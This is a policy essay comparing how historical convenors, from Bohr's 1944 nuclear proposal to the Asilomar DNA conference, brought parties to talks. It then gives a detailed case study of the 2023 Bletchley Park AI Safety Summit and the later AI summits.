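The two governments could have offered Moscow scientific cooperation and a part in the new atomic industry. But Bohr thought that if they waited, being the only owners of the atomic bomb would spoil the invitation. In a second memorandum in March 1945, he warned that a late approach might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. On this view, the same invitation can seem like friendly advice or a threat depending on when it is made.

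Bohr's influential supporters included Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, and Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who took the idea to Roosevelt. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Roosevelt listened with great interest, and that Bohr was enormously encouraged after a long talk with the president in August 1944. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza also wrote to Bohr, inviting him to come and work in Russia. Bohr concluded that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems, and replied that he had other plans.

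Winston Churchill refused. When Bohr went to see him, the prime minister and his scientific adviser began bickering, and Bohr had little chance to speak. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, dated 22 May, Bohr (1944) wrote that he might have given the wrong impression of his confidential conversation in Washington, and that Roosevelt hoped to find a way to handle the matter with Churchill. Oppenheimer knew of no reply to the letter.

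Churchill's opinion mattered so much because he had a veto. A 1943 agreement barred each government from telling third parties about the bomb without the other's consent, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. In September 1944 the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and put their refusal in writing. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) rejects a proposal to inform the world about the project and calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer objected that Bohr had never proposed informing the world, only talking to Stalin. Oppenheimer admired Bohr and was hardly neutral, but the July memorandum supports his objection. By then secrecy towards Moscow had already partly failed. Roosevelt had known since at least September 1943 that Soviet spies had penetrated the project, according to the International Churchill Society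 (2013).

In July 1945 President Truman casually mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. A report to Stalin in the Wilson Center (1945) archive describes how Soviet agents went to Denmark that November under a pretext to get information from Bohr. Talks on international control opened at the United Nations in 1946 but failed.

Bohr had the standing of a prestige convenor, which got him meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt. But he doesn't fit any of the three kinds of convenor, because he was asking the two leaders to convene talks rather than convening them himself. They never put the idea to the Soviet government, so it had no chance to refuse.

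### Atoms for Peace and the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1953–57

President Dwight Eisenhower made his invitation publicly, in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the countries with nuclear programmes give uranium and fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, to a new international agency. The agency would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. He offered to start with private talks among the governments most involved.

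Most governments had an obvious reason to take part, without any threats from Eisenhower, because the United States could supply reactors, training and enriched uranium, and very few other countries could. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements and found that such benefit-sharing still encourages states to join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

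The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the agency without a promise that nuclear weapons would never be used. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also reasonably objected that power reactors would spread material for bombs. In September 1954 the United States announced that it would go ahead without the Soviet Union, which said at about the same time that it was willing to talk again. The Americans had begun drafting a statute with seven other governments, several of them uranium producers. By early 1956 the group had grown to twelve and included the Soviet Union and India. Staying away would have left the new agency's rules to the Soviet Union's rivals, though Soviet leaders may have had other reasons for returning.

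The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency was adopted at a conference at UN headquarters in 1956. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites the conference in its proposal for AI. The People's Republic of China was not invited. India attended and fought hard against the inspection rules, which its delegation thought unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, but 81 states approved the text unanimously. The agency opened the next year. Its board now reserves 13 of 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, which gives the states whose participation mattered most a permanent say. Inspection remained difficult. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the agency's inspectors then confirmed violations.

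Eisenhower is the clearest example of a resource convenor among the six. But the Soviet Union, the most important participant, had its own reactors and uranium, so the resource does not explain why it came. The United States also did not reserve the resource for those who joined. It was soon supplying research reactors through dozens of agreements with individual countries, and the common stock of material Eisenhower had described remained small.

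### The first Pugwash conference, 1957

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto against nuclear war, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat then began arranging the meeting, although they had no government backing, budget or venue.

Einstein had wanted to act much earlier. According to CERN Courier, when he learned that Bohr's approach had failed, he suggested that the two of them inform leading scientists in the key countries. Bohr talked him out of it, and in 1955 declined to sign the manifesto.

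Russell could offer his guests distinguished company and a private conversation across the Cold War divide, but he could not pay their fares. Within days of the manifesto, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, offered to finance a meeting at Pugwash, his birthplace in Nova Scotia. The organisers at first preferred an offer from India, but the Suez crisis disrupted their plan for a conference in New Delhi in January 1957, so they went back to Eaton.

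Twenty-two people came to Pugwash in July 1957, including seven from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one from China. The Soviet scientists could not have travelled without their government's approval, so Moscow must have seen some use in the meeting. It probably risked little, since nobody there could commit a government to anything. The usual histories do not give a full list of those who declined, which would be more informative than the guest list.

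The group set up a committee to continue the meetings, which regularly brought Soviet and Western scientists together through the worst years of the Cold War. Some participants advised their governments, and supporters credit Pugwash with helping to make later treaties possible. It is hard to say how much Pugwash contributed, because governments were also talking through other channels. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

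Russell fits the description of a prestige convenor, except that he had the prestige two years before the meeting took place. Eaton's money removed an expense that would have kept willing people at home. It was not the kind of reward that a resource convenor offers, as few eminent physicists would cross the Atlantic for a free stay in a fishing village. In the earlier rule for deciding whether to attend, Eaton reduced the burden C, while the signatures on the manifesto raised the reward R. But Eaton was outspokenly friendly to the Soviet Union, which made it easier for American critics to dismiss the meetings as propaganda, and the organisers later looked for other sponsors.

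### The Geneva Conference of Experts, 1958

Two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, convened the Geneva conference. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that technical experts study whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. Khrushchev agreed in May. The experts met at the UN's building in Geneva, but the UN did not choose the subject or the participants.

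Neither leader had much to offer except the meeting itself, and each could embarrass the other by appearing more willing to stop testing. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests when it announced on 31 March that it was suspending testing. Public alarm about radioactive fallout was growing, so Eisenhower would have looked bad if he had ignored the announcement. A study by experts let him respond without promising to stop testing.

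The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent experts on one side, and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania on the other. The meeting nearly fell through in late June, when Moscow demanded assurance that its purpose was to end testing, which Washington would not give in advance. The American delegation flew to Geneva anyway, and the Soviet delegation turned up. Opponents inside the governments included the physicist Edward Teller and the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, who disliked the idea of a test ban but could not stop the president from sending a delegation.

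After seven weeks the experts agreed that a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, with some inspections on the ground, could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons. The next day Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations, which began on 31 October. Then new data from underground tests in Nevada suggested that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the technical findings, and many suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. France, which had taken part in the experts' meeting, tested its first bomb in 1960 and did not sign.

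Prestige is the closest of the three kinds of convenor to this case, because it was awkward for either side to refuse to check the facts. But none of them fits well, because all three involve a host who wants something from a guest, and here each side was both host and guest.

### The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, 1975

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about creating dangerous microbes by accident. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference had discussed the risks. Berg and four colleagues organised that conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, for February 1975.

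The pause gave researchers a strong reason to attend, because they wanted to resume their experiments and the meeting would produce the rules for doing so. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, helped fund the conference and paid for much of the research under discussion, so everyone there knew it could attach conditions to its grants.

About 140 people attended, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. Two of the sharpest critics of restrictions, the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, came and argued against strict rules. Late in the meeting, the lawyers explained that a laboratory accident could lead to lawsuits and government regulation, which made many scientists more willing to write their own rules. Some who wanted more caution had little voice. Science for the People, a group of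 politically radical scientists, sent an open letter asking that workers and the public take part in the decisions.

The participants replaced the pause with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments needed safer laboratories and weaker strains of bacteria. In 1976 the NIH turned these into guidelines for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. Attendance did not guarantee a government's good conduct. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons, in breach of a convention it had joined.

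Berg's committee was a prestige convenor backed by a resource convenor, the NIH. The committee could not forbid experiments, and scientists observed the pause mainly because people they respected had asked them to. The later guidelines depended on NIH money. The case fits these categories least well in that the organisers had themselves asked for the pause that gave scientists such a strong reason to attend the meeting.

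### Did political incentives have to shift first?

Leicht uses the Washington conference to argue that governments do not start talks just because they have good reasons to. The naval race was expensive and pointless for years, he writes, but a chance to end it came only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He expects agreements on AI to come about the same way, in a hurry, after some harm or cost has changed what leaders want.

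| Case | What had changed at home | Fit with Leicht's account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921 | Congress and public turned against naval spending; slumps in Britain and Japan | Good |
| Bohr, 1944 | Nothing; the public did not know of the bomb | Good, since no talks followed |
| IAEA, 1953–57 | American fear of Soviet hydrogen bombs; little visible change in Moscow | Partial |
| Pugwash, 1957 | Soviet scientists could travel more freely after Stalin's death | Weak; money and the Suez crisis decided the date |
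| Geneva, 1958 | Alarm about fallout; new scientific advisers in the White House | Good |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Nothing comparable; no known accident | Poor |

Even the case Leicht chose is more complicated than he suggests. According to Maurer in The National Interest, Harding wanted more ships, but Congress did not want to pay for them. Incentives did shift, but because of this dispute within the American government, and a president with more support in Congress might have built the fleet.

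In two of the other cases, governments reacted to each other more than to their own voters. The Soviet Union returned to the talks on the atomic agency when the other governments were about to proceed without it, and the Soviet pause in testing put pressure on Eisenhower in 1958. A convenor can sometimes bring about this kind of change. The United States did so by starting to draft the agency's statute without the Soviet Union, whereas Borah and his fellow senators could do nothing about the British economy.

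Asilomar is the clearest exception, because its organisers acted before any harm had occurred. But they needed the cooperation of laboratories, and the pause delayed certain experiments by only some months. Leicht is writing about governments giving up military or economic advantages, so Asilomar does not refute him.

Bohr's failure supports Leicht's prediction that preventive diplomacy will not attract leaders who see no need for it, but gives less support to the idea of waiting for a better moment. After Hiroshima everybody knew about the bomb, many leaders wanted international control, and talks opened within a year, but the talks failed, as Bohr had feared. We can't know whether Stalin would have responded better in 1944, but the change in incentives that made the talks possible did not make them succeed. Leicht himself warns that reactive agreements can be bad or short-lived, citing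 the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which did not last.

The critics' objection to ripeness applies here too. Leaders' incentives are always changing a little, so anyone who knows that talks took place can find an earlier change. A fair test would require naming the expected change in advance and counting the times incentives changed but nobody met.

### What the historical cases can and cannot show

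Six cases are too few to estimate how often any kind of convenor succeeds, and they are not independent. Bohr's ideas influenced the scientists who later went to Pugwash, and the atomic agency, Pugwash and the Geneva experts all belong to the same few years of the Cold War. Anything peculiar to that period, such as the thaw after Stalin's death, would have affected all three.

These cases are also famous, most of them because they led to results. Research in this field often favors successful cases in this way. Wasil and colleagues, for example, chose five agreements that governments had concluded. That choice suits their purpose of learning how to design an agreement, but readers can't learn from those cases why other proposals never reached a first meeting.

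Bohr's case helps to correct this, but only a little, because it also survives thanks to his fame. An obscure adviser with the same idea would have left even less of a record, and the record of Bohr's refusal by the two leaders was nearly lost. Roosevelt showed the Hyde Park document to none of his advisers, and after his death American officials had no authenticated copy and had to ask London for one. Churchill sent them the text in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, but the State Department's printed version has a row of dots where the point about Bohr should be.

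Diplomatic archives record some of the invitations that governments declined. The United States declined to attend the Genoa Conference of 1922 only weeks after hosting the successful Washington Naval Conference, and the Office of the Historian's *Decision by the United States not to participate in the Genoa Conference* lists the telegrams. A historian could search such archives for declined invitations and compare them with accepted ones. The same comparison for AI talks will have to wait, since governments usually keep diplomatic papers closed for decades.

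Readers can also draw different lessons for convenors from the same event. Leicht blames the failure of the 1919 Paris peace conference on leaders who sidelined their experts in order to punish Germany. An article from the United Nations (2014) points to the conference's limited membership and its timing, so soon after the war. Maurer, writing about nuclear weapons, doubts that the Washington conference is a good guide to present relations between the United States and China. He finds the 1930s, when the naval treaties collapsed, a closer match.

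The 1958 Geneva talks show that bitter rivals can discuss a weapon before settling the political terms, and Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to restrain their own work. Neither case makes the same outcome likely for AI.

### Private firms

No private firm had to agree in any of the six cases. Governments owned the battleships and the bombs. Shipyards stood to lose contracts from naval limits, but they had no seat at the Washington conference and could only lobby from outside. In 1927 three American shipbuilding companies paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against the next naval conference. The arrangement became public when he sued them for more money.

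Businessmen appear in the Cold War cases, but in other roles. Eaton paid for Pugwash but had no nuclear product to restrain. James Fisk, an executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the American delegation at Geneva in 1958, but he represented his government. American companies built reactors for export under Atoms for Peace, but the government still owned the fuel, so Eisenhower could make his offer without inviting the companies to any meeting.

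Asilomar is the closest precedent for AI because the attendees did the research themselves. Most of them worked for universities and public institutes. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that this had let them speak freely, and that doing so would be harder now that so many scientists work for companies. The move to companies began almost immediately. Genentech, one of the first firms to sell products made with recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, the year of the NIH guidelines, which did not bind private companies that took no federal money.

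Some writers still find the nuclear comparison useful. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that governing the most advanced AI means dealing with only five to ten very large companies. He adds that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each item under nuclear export controls. He proposes making access to chips conditional on accepting oversight. This is a good argument that regulators could find and pressure the companies, but it does not show that a company will come to a voluntary meeting for the reasons that brought Japan to Washington. Biologists had a reason to join the 1974 pause, since ignoring it risked their colleagues' respect and perhaps a grant, but an AI company that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor.

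## Bletchley Park, 2023: a case study of the first AI safety summit

Unlike the earlier convenors, the British government needed private companies to take part when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Three of these companies had encouraged the government to hold a summit.

### How the summit came about

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain host a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019, but none took place. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the idea's return to May 2023, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates the meeting to 24 May.

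Readly's *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?* (2023) calls the summit Sunak's "brainchild". He certainly took the political risk, but some of his most important guests wanted the meeting before he announced it. In Wood and Gray's scheme, Sunak was a facilitator for the three companies among them, because they had asked him to act. Most governments had not asked, so he had to persuade them.

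Sunak discussed AI with the other G7 leaders at Hiroshima in May, then announced the summit on 7 June while visiting Washington. According to ITPro Today, he said there that he and President Biden had agreed to work together on AI safety. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* claimed that Britain ranked third in AI, behind the United States and China, and could act faster outside the EU. It also included endorsements from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

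At that point the summit had no venue and no date more exact than "this autumn". The government announced both on 24 August, in a release that Bletchley Park republished, and said it had appointed two organisers, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black. Clifford had co-founded a startup incubator, and ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* describes him as Sunak's "sherpa", the diplomatic term for someone who prepares a summit for a leader. According to the UK government, the two organisers began formal discussions with countries and AI developers in the week of 4 September. That left only about eight weeks to agree a text with two dozen governments.

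People outside government contributed ideas to the summit. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, recalls that staff of the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank he then led, worked privately with British officials. The staff argued for an international panel of scientists and a commitment to test models before release, and they helped outline an AI institute. All three ideas featured in the summit's results, though other people were proposing similar things.

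### Narrowing the subject

In June the announced subject was the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", which covered almost any AI risk. By the end of October the government had narrowed it considerably, to frontier AI and some specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day.

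The summit would concentrate on the risks of misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems meant to follow human values and instructions. Officials did not deny that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate or eliminate jobs, but they argued that national governments and existing bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better places to deal with those problems.

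The focus on frontier AI had practical advantages for a host with little time. Few companies build frontier models, so the list of essential guests was short. Most governments had no settled policy on loss of control and so had little to defend. A session on bias or copyright would have reopened arguments they were already having at home. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) also credits the early summits with filling a gap left by the OECD, the G7 and the UN. A week before the opening, the government published a discussion paper on frontier AI's capabilities and risks, so the guests had the host's account of the problem before they arrived.

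### Drawing up the guest list

The government planned for about 100 participants, to keep the discussion small and focused, and about 150 came. It said it wanted a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives who had "already done thinking in this area". This description was loose enough to let the government choose whom to invite.

UKTN (2023) relayed a report that by 7 September Britain had invited only six of the EU's 27 members: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Those six were the only EU members on the final list. Besides Europe and the G7, the list included large developing countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, and smaller ones such as Kenya and Rwanda.

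The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies and seven multilateral organisations as confirmed attendees. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies, half of them headquartered in the United States. Guests from China included its government, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The lists of countries differ in a few places. UKTN expected South Africa to attend, but it is on neither the confirmed list nor the declaration, and it is unclear whether it declined. Chile is missing from the confirmed list but joined the declaration. New Zealand is on the confirmed list but joined the declaration only in October 2024. It was between governments after an election in October 2023, which may fully explain the delay.

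### Two days, two groups, two texts

On the first day, a wide group held roundtables on the risks of frontier AI and on what different parties should do about them. The second day was for a smaller group of leaders and companies.

| | 1 November | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments in the text | 28 countries, including the UK, and the EU | 10 countries, including the UK, and the EU |
| China | Took part | Absent |
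| Companies in the text | None | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI |
| Text | Bletchley Declaration | Chair's statement on safety testing |
| Main promise | To study the risks together and keep meeting | To collaborate on testing new models before and after release |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response, and meet again in 2024. The declaration allows that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government could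 sign it without changing any law. The UK government published it on the summit's first day, so officials must have settled most of the wording before the ministers met.

The second day's text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more specific. The ten countries and the EU accepted a role in making sure that someone other than the developer tests frontier models, particularly for risks to national security and public safety. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results where it was safe. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

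Each government was to be responsible for the models developed in its own country, under its own law. Since most of the companies were American, the main responsibility fell to the US government. The statement is also the chair's record of a session, not a signed agreement, and it sets no penalty for a company that refuses a test.

Some accounts treat the two texts as one. Cuéllar writes that Britain persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign the commitment on testing before release, but none of the four appears in the testing statement. They joined only the declaration, which mentions safety testing in general terms. The difference matters when judging the summit, because a much narrower group made the specific commitment than joined the declaration.

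All the countries at the summit backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

### The invitation to China

In June Sunak had spoken of "likeminded allies" working on an international framework. Inviting China meant going beyond that group, and many in his party objected. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote asking him to reconsider. City AM's *UK minister* reports her warning that Beijing had a "fundamentally different attitude" to AI.

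The objectors could point to plenty in Britain's recent policy towards China. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Britain had excluded the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks and joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed actors for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange email servers. In 2022 the heads of the British and American security services had appeared together to warn about China's growing technical capabilities. It was reasonable to ask why, after all this, the government wanted to discuss dangerous AI with Chinese officials.

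Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, answered that Britain would share new technology only with its allies, whereas the summit was about "ensuring the safety of our species". This distinction between innovation and safety works in general discussion but is harder to maintain in detail, because a test that shows how a model could help with a cyberattack also contains some information about cyberattacks. Sunak's team had a more practical reason to invite China. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, though nobody was sure Beijing would accept.

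China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. He was senior enough to speak for his government and endorse the declaration, but ranked well below Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, or Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister. Sending a vice-minister would have limited Beijing's embarrassment if the meeting had gone badly. In *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) treats China's presence as important but adds that questions remained about its cooperation with the United States.

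Wu took part on the first day. Quartz reports that China did not attend the second, which Britain described as a meeting of countries "with shared values", so it had presumably not been invited. The two-day design let Sunak satisfy both sides of the argument, because China joined the general declaration but no Chinese official or company took part in the plan for testing models. But Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, also argued that a serious strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers. By that standard, the second day, which was the more practical one, left out one of the two most important countries.

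### What the main guests gained

The summit gave the United States an opportunity to present its own policies. On 30 October Biden issued an executive order that required developers of models more powerful than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Harris announced in Britain that the United States would create its own AI safety institute. Cuéllar says that the summit spurred the order. It more likely affected the order's timing than its contents, because such a long document takes months to prepare. By attending, the United States also kept Britain from defining the subject alone. ITPro Today noted that the White House did not share Sunak's emphasis on doomsday scenarios.

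China gained recognition as a leading AI power while the United States was restricting its access to advanced chips. The chair's summary also lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative alongside other countries' efforts, and the declaration has a passage on helping developing countries build AI capacity, a cause Beijing promotes. In return, China promised only to keep talking and to study the risks.

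The EU was negotiating its AI Act and arguing over how to treat general-purpose models. Britain had advertised its freedom from EU rules when it announced the summit, so the European Commission had some reason to want to take part. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, joined the closed final session, and both texts name the EU as a participant in its own right. The 21 member states that Britain had not invited therefore had some representation.

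The companies gained access to leaders who might later regulate them, and a say in how testing would work. In return, Britain asked them to explain their safety practices in public. Seven of them published AI safety policies on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government had suggested nine subjects for these policies:

- how a company would decide whether to train or release more capable models
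- evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- what to report to governments and others
- security, including protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work)
- how outsiders could report weaknesses
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on AI risks
- monitoring for misuse
- checks on training data

In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a statement on 9 November 2023, the government argued that publication let the public scrutinise the companies. That is true, although each company chose its own wording and could change it later. The guests pressed all frontier developers to publish more, and companies made further commitments in Seoul in 2024.

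The G7 produced a similar text in the same week without a summit of this kind. On 30 October, under Japan's presidency, it published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its governments had begun this work in May as the Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists 11 voluntary actions for developers, such as assessing risks before release, watching for misuse afterwards, reporting a system's limits and protecting it from theft. According to the chair's summary, participants at Bletchley expected the code to set a baseline for frontier developers.

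The G7 code has much more detail than the Bletchley Declaration on what a company should do, but it was an agreement among only seven rich democracies and the EU. Britain's main contribution was to bring in other countries, including China, India and Brazil.

### Why a middle power succeeded

Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks the United States' influence over the AI industry, the EU's power over its market, and China's economic weight. Britain could not force anyone to attend and had little to offer those who did. At least five explanations for its success are plausible. The order of events helps to judge them, because whatever led invitees to accept must have happened before they did so.

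Bletchley Park was an excellent venue for the summit because British codebreakers used early computers there during the Second World War, and Alan Turing worked there. The government announced the site only on 24 August, after Biden and two of the company chiefs had endorsed the summit. The site may have helped attract later guests, but Britain's wider standing mattered earlier, especially its position as the home of Google DeepMind and a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

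Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, at the summit itself, so nobody can have come because of the institute's record. Its reputation came later. In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected such a body to go badly wrong, but that this one moved as fast as a startup. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, already existed before the summit, with £100 million and a well-connected head, Ian Hogarth, and it gave demonstrations to the guests. Velasco and colleagues also count the early hosts' expertise as an advantage. That expertise probably made Britain a more credible host, but it explains the testing plan better than it explains why the guests came.

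Personal contacts matter most with the companies. Sunak had many connections in Silicon Valley, and he met the three chief executives two weeks before he announced the summit. His contacts with other leaders seem to have achieved less. Biden did not come. Harris confirmed only on 26 October, six days before the opening, and von der Leyen had still not confirmed by then (Institute for Government, 2023).

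**Public alarm.** ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Public alarm explains why a summit took place in 2023 but not why it took place in Britain. It also helps explain the American order, the G7 code and a new UN advisory body on AI, and France was planning its own AI summit for November. The alarm was also connected to Sunak's contacts, because the three chief executives he had met signed the May statement.

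Quartz noted that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. This kept the burden of attending (C in the earlier decision rule) low for nearly everyone. The explanation fits China especially well, since sending a vice-minister and agreeing to a general declaration placed very little burden on Beijing. But the low burden doesn't fully explain who attended, because many meetings involve no binding commitments and few of them attract an American vice-president.

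The most likely account combines several of these. Public alarm made leaders want to do something about AI, and Britain moved early, with the main companies already behind it. The companies' presence gave governments a reason to attend, and the agenda was undemanding enough that few had cause to refuse. Once the United States and the companies were coming, staying away would have looked odd. On this account, Britain was a prestige convenor, though much of its prestige came from its guests.

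### Criticisms and replies

Few heads of government came. Apart from Sunak, Meloni was the only G7 prime minister or president present. Emmanuel Macron did not attend, though UKTN had thought he was likely to. In his closing speech, Sunak stressed instead that the summit was the first to bring together the chief executives of leading AI companies, the countries most advanced in using AI, academia and civil society. Their presence partly makes up for the missing leaders, since the head of OpenAI matters more than most presidents for testing models. It helps less with the declaration, which depends on governments giving AI safety their attention and money.

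The summit's ambitions also shrank. Sunak had said he wanted to make Britain the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* reports that he first billed the summit as a chance to lead the world to an agreement on safe use. The June announcement promised that countries would "agree safety measures". By September, the first of the five official objectives was a shared understanding of the risks. In a speech the week before the summit, Sunak argued that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" who had told the public of grave dangers and then declined to regulate.

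Kyle had a point about domestic law, but a demand for binding international rules would probably have driven most participants away. Writing just before the summit, Clifford described the more modest aim of helping governments build their own capacity to test AI. The summit did well by that measure, since Britain and the United States both announced institutes that week.

Civil society groups complained that they had been left out. More than 100 organisations and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity and marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The Institute for Government mentioned criticism of a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks.

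The organisers replied that the event had to be small and that other people could contribute beforehand. They held official events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK, and took questions from the public online. The guest list included critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but universities and research institutes dominated it, and it included no trade unions.

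Their views had some effect on the discussion. Cuéllar recalls delegates urging others not to neglect bias, disinformation and lost jobs, and according to the chair's summary, participants asked governments to tackle present harms with the same energy as future ones. But the groups consulted in October could not change the guest list, and speaking at a workshop was a poor substitute for taking part in the ministers' discussions.

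Later assessments were mostly favourable. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* calls the summit a very good idea, very well executed overall, though it describes Sunak's decision to interview Elon Musk in public as "silly". The Blavatnik School was on the guest list, as were Cuéllar's Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Ritchie and colleagues work. Velasco and colleagues drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. Their assessments may still be right, but people who attended or helped to prepare a meeting have some reason to think it worthwhile. The Institute for Government was not on the list and had been critical beforehand, so its assessment carries more weight. Its *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* concluded that Sunak had obtained concrete announcements that nobody could have counted on before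 the summit.

### What a single case can show about causes

The Bletchley Park summit showed that a country can bring American and Chinese officials to the same meeting on AI safety without being a superpower and without using threats or large rewards. The order of events also rules out some explanations for why guests came, such as the new institute's record, which did not yet exist.

A single case cannot show how much each of the remaining causes contributed, because they were all present together. The summit might have attracted the same guests without Bletchley Park, or without Sunak's friends in California. Britain in 2018 offers a rough comparison. When the Lords committee made its proposal that year, the country already had Bletchley Park, Google DeepMind and its seat on the Security Council, but there was little public alarm and no request from the companies. No summit followed, so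 prestige alone was probably not enough. This is weak evidence, though, because the government of the day does not seem to have invited anybody.

The dates of the replies to the 2023 invitations would be better evidence. An acceptance in September, before most others had committed, would suggest that Britain's invitation was enough to attract the invitee, while one in the last week of October may have been a response to the other names on the list.

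## Who attended and who signed at later summits and UN meetings

After Bletchley, the summit series moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In the summer of 2026, the United Nations and China each held a large meeting of their own. A dash in the table means the delegation's rank is unclear.

| Meeting | Convenor | Who was present | US delegation | Chinese delegation | Text and signatories | Notable non-signers |
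|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | 19 governments listed at the ministers' session | Leaders' and ministers' sessions | Ministers' session only | Seoul Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Over 90 countries | Vice-president | Vice-premier | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | US, UK |
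| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Over 100 countries | Head of the White House science office | – | New Delhi declaration: nearly 90 countries and organisations | No leading AI power |
| Geneva, July 2026 | United Nations | All 193 member states | Senior adviser in the White House science office | – | No declaration reported | – |
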